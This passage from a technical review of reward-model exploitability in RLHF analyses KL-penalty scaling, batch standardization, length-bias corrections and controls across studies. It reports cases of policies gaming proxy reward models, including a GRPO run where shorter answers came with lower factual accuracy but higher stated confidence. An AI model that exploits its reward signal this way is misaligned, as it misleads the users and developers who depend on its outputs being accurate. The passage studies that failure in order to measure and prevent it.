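where g is the reward model's estimated reliance on the feature. Suppose a score is the sum of a length term and a formatting term, each with variance 1, and the correlation between them is 0.5. The score has a variance of 3. Subtracting the length term leaves a variance of 1, so the standard deviation falls by a factor of 1.73. If the correlation were −0.8, the variance would rise from 0.4 to 1 instead. A correction can thus strengthen or weaken the KL penalty relative to the scores, in addition to removing the bias.

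To separate the two effects, Lamparth and colleagues multiply the corrected scores by

α = (size of the original scores) / (size of the corrected scores),

where size means the root mean square on a fixed test set. Training on the corrected scores with a KL coefficient of β gives the same optimal policy as training on the rescaled ones with α · β. In the first example α is 1.73, so an ordinary before-and-after comparison at the same β also makes the penalty 1.73 times as strong. Rescaling can even reverse the measured change in another feature, such as how confident the answers sound. The root mean square also includes each prompt's arbitrary offset, which doesn't affect the policy, so the standard deviation within prompts is a better measure of size for this purpose.

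#### Batch standardization

Equalizing the scores before training isn't enough if the training code then standardizes them in every batch. When the code divides the scores by their standard deviation and subtracts the KL penalty afterwards, the effective coefficient for the original scores is

β · (standard deviation of the scores in the batch).

With β = 0.05, the effective penalty coefficient (β times the standard deviation of the scores) is 0.10 when the standard deviation is 2 and 0.025 when it is 0.5. The penalty therefore weakens fourfold if the policy's responses become more alike during training and the standard deviation falls from 2 to 0.5. Two runs whose reward models have the same spread at the start can end up with different penalties. Lamparth and colleagues recommend reporting the spread during training as well as on the fixed test set. A developer could also turn standardization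 off or divide the scores by the same constant in both runs.

#### Why benchmarks cannot replace the test

A fixed set of test responses cannot show whether a correction worked, even if the developer knows the true quality of every response. Lamparth and colleagues prove this with four cases that share the same reward model, correction and test set, and differ only in the starting policy. Every score computed on the test set is the same in all four cases, but the outcomes after optimization differ. The correction succeeds in the first case, improves quality but also changes another irrelevant feature in the second, replaces one bias with another in the third, and lowers quality without adding a new bias in the fourth. They recommend testing with at least two starting policies from different model families.

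The researchers also re-tested a published method that fits a smooth curve of score against length and subtracts it. When all AlpacaEval responses were pooled, the method reduced the average strength of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across five reward models. But best-of-N compares responses to the same prompt, and within prompts, four of the five models preferred shorter answers after the correction. For three of them, the correlation was stronger than before.

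Reinforcement learning can move a bias to a feature that nobody is measuring. Researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy with GRPO, using four seeds for each of three length penalties. The strongest penalty shortened the average answer from 204 to 170 tokens and left accuracy on multiple-choice questions unchanged. However, accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%, while the policy's stated confidence in its answers rose from 0.80 to 0.84. A gold measure that covered only length and multiple-choice accuracy would not have detected this harm. All the runs used β = 0.02, so differences in how far the policies moved may have contributed to these changes.

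### Losses compared at equal KL

Few experiments compare margins or label smoothing at equal KL. The NormBT study made such a comparison with best-of-N. Yang and colleagues made another while testing their own method, which trains the reward model to keep its ability to generate text.

Yang and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter gold model label 20,000 pairs, and trained proxies based on Gemma 2B and Mistral 7B. They compared the ordinary loss, a margin, label smoothing, ensembles and their own method, using up to 405 samples for each of 1,000 prompts. With some of the baselines, gold reward levelled off or fell beyond a KL divergence of 4 nats. They say the margin made the reward model more robust, but less so than their own method did. With Mistral 7B, their method reached a gold reward of 1.5, compared with 0.5 for the ordinary loss.

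Because the comparison uses best-of-N at equal KL, score scale cannot explain the margin's advantage. The added information might explain it, since the margins came from ratings in the dataset that the ordinary loss did not use. The experiment did not test a constant or shuffled margin to rule this out.

The evidence on smoothing is weaker still. The discussion of the optimization results doesn't mention smoothing, and the printed formula for the loss is

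−[(1 − ε) · log σ(gap) − ε · log σ(gap)].

This formula simplifies to (1 − 2ε) times the ordinary loss, or 0.8 times it at their setting of ε = 0.1, so it does no smoothing. The second term should contain σ(−gap) and be preceded by a plus sign. This may only be a misprint, but if the code matched the formula, the experiment compared the ordinary loss with the same loss multiplied by 0.8.

The same researchers also ran PPO with β = 0. Gold reward began to fall early in training with the baselines but kept rising with their method. They compared the methods by training step, which doesn't control for the speed of training.

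The optimizer can change which reward model looks best. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, tested several reward models on prompts from a different source than the models' training data. The text-generation method raised gold reward under PPO, but under best-of-N its gold reward fell as KL increased. With ODIN, which separates length from quality, gold reward fell under PPO and rose under best-of-N.

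Zhang and colleagues got their best results under both optimizers from a model trained on preference pairs and ratings of attributes such as helpfulness and coherence. Like the margins, the ratings added information. The gold model was trained on different preference data than the proxies, so part of any fall in gold reward could reflect a disagreement between the datasets rather than exploitation. Yang and colleagues avoided this problem by having the gold model label the proxies' training pairs.

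### Controls in the main studies

The table lists the controls in the main studies of exploitability.

| Study | Change tested | Gold measure | Equal KL | Equal scale | Repeated runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Reward model size, amount of data | 6B gold model | Yes | Rescaled after the runs | For some results |
| Coste and colleagues | Ensembles | 7B gold model | Yes | No, but β varied | Three in the main PPO comparison |
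| Wolf and colleagues | Repeated retraining | 7B gold model | Yes | Only when comparing proxy with gold | Eight in most cases |
| Aouad and colleagues | Amount of data, label noise | 70B gold model | Compared peaks over a full sweep | Not needed | None reported |
| Yang and colleagues | Text-generation term, margin, smoothing | 7B gold model | Best-of-N only | Not needed for best-of-N, no for PPO | None reported |
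| Xie and colleagues | NormBT | 7B gold model | Yes, best-of-N | Not needed | Five, for accuracy only |
| Zhu and colleagues | Iterative data smoothing | 6B gold model | In simulated bandits only | No | One in the bandits |
| Hong and colleagues | Penalty on score size | ArmoRM | No | No | Four, for accuracy only |
| Fu and colleagues | Bounded rewards | DeepSeek-V3 as judge | No, same β | No | None reported |
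| Gui and colleagues | Number of samples | Correct answers | Yes, best-of-N | Not needed | Used finished reward models |
| Lamparth and colleagues, GRPO runs | Length penalty | Accuracy on factual questions | No, same β | No | Four |
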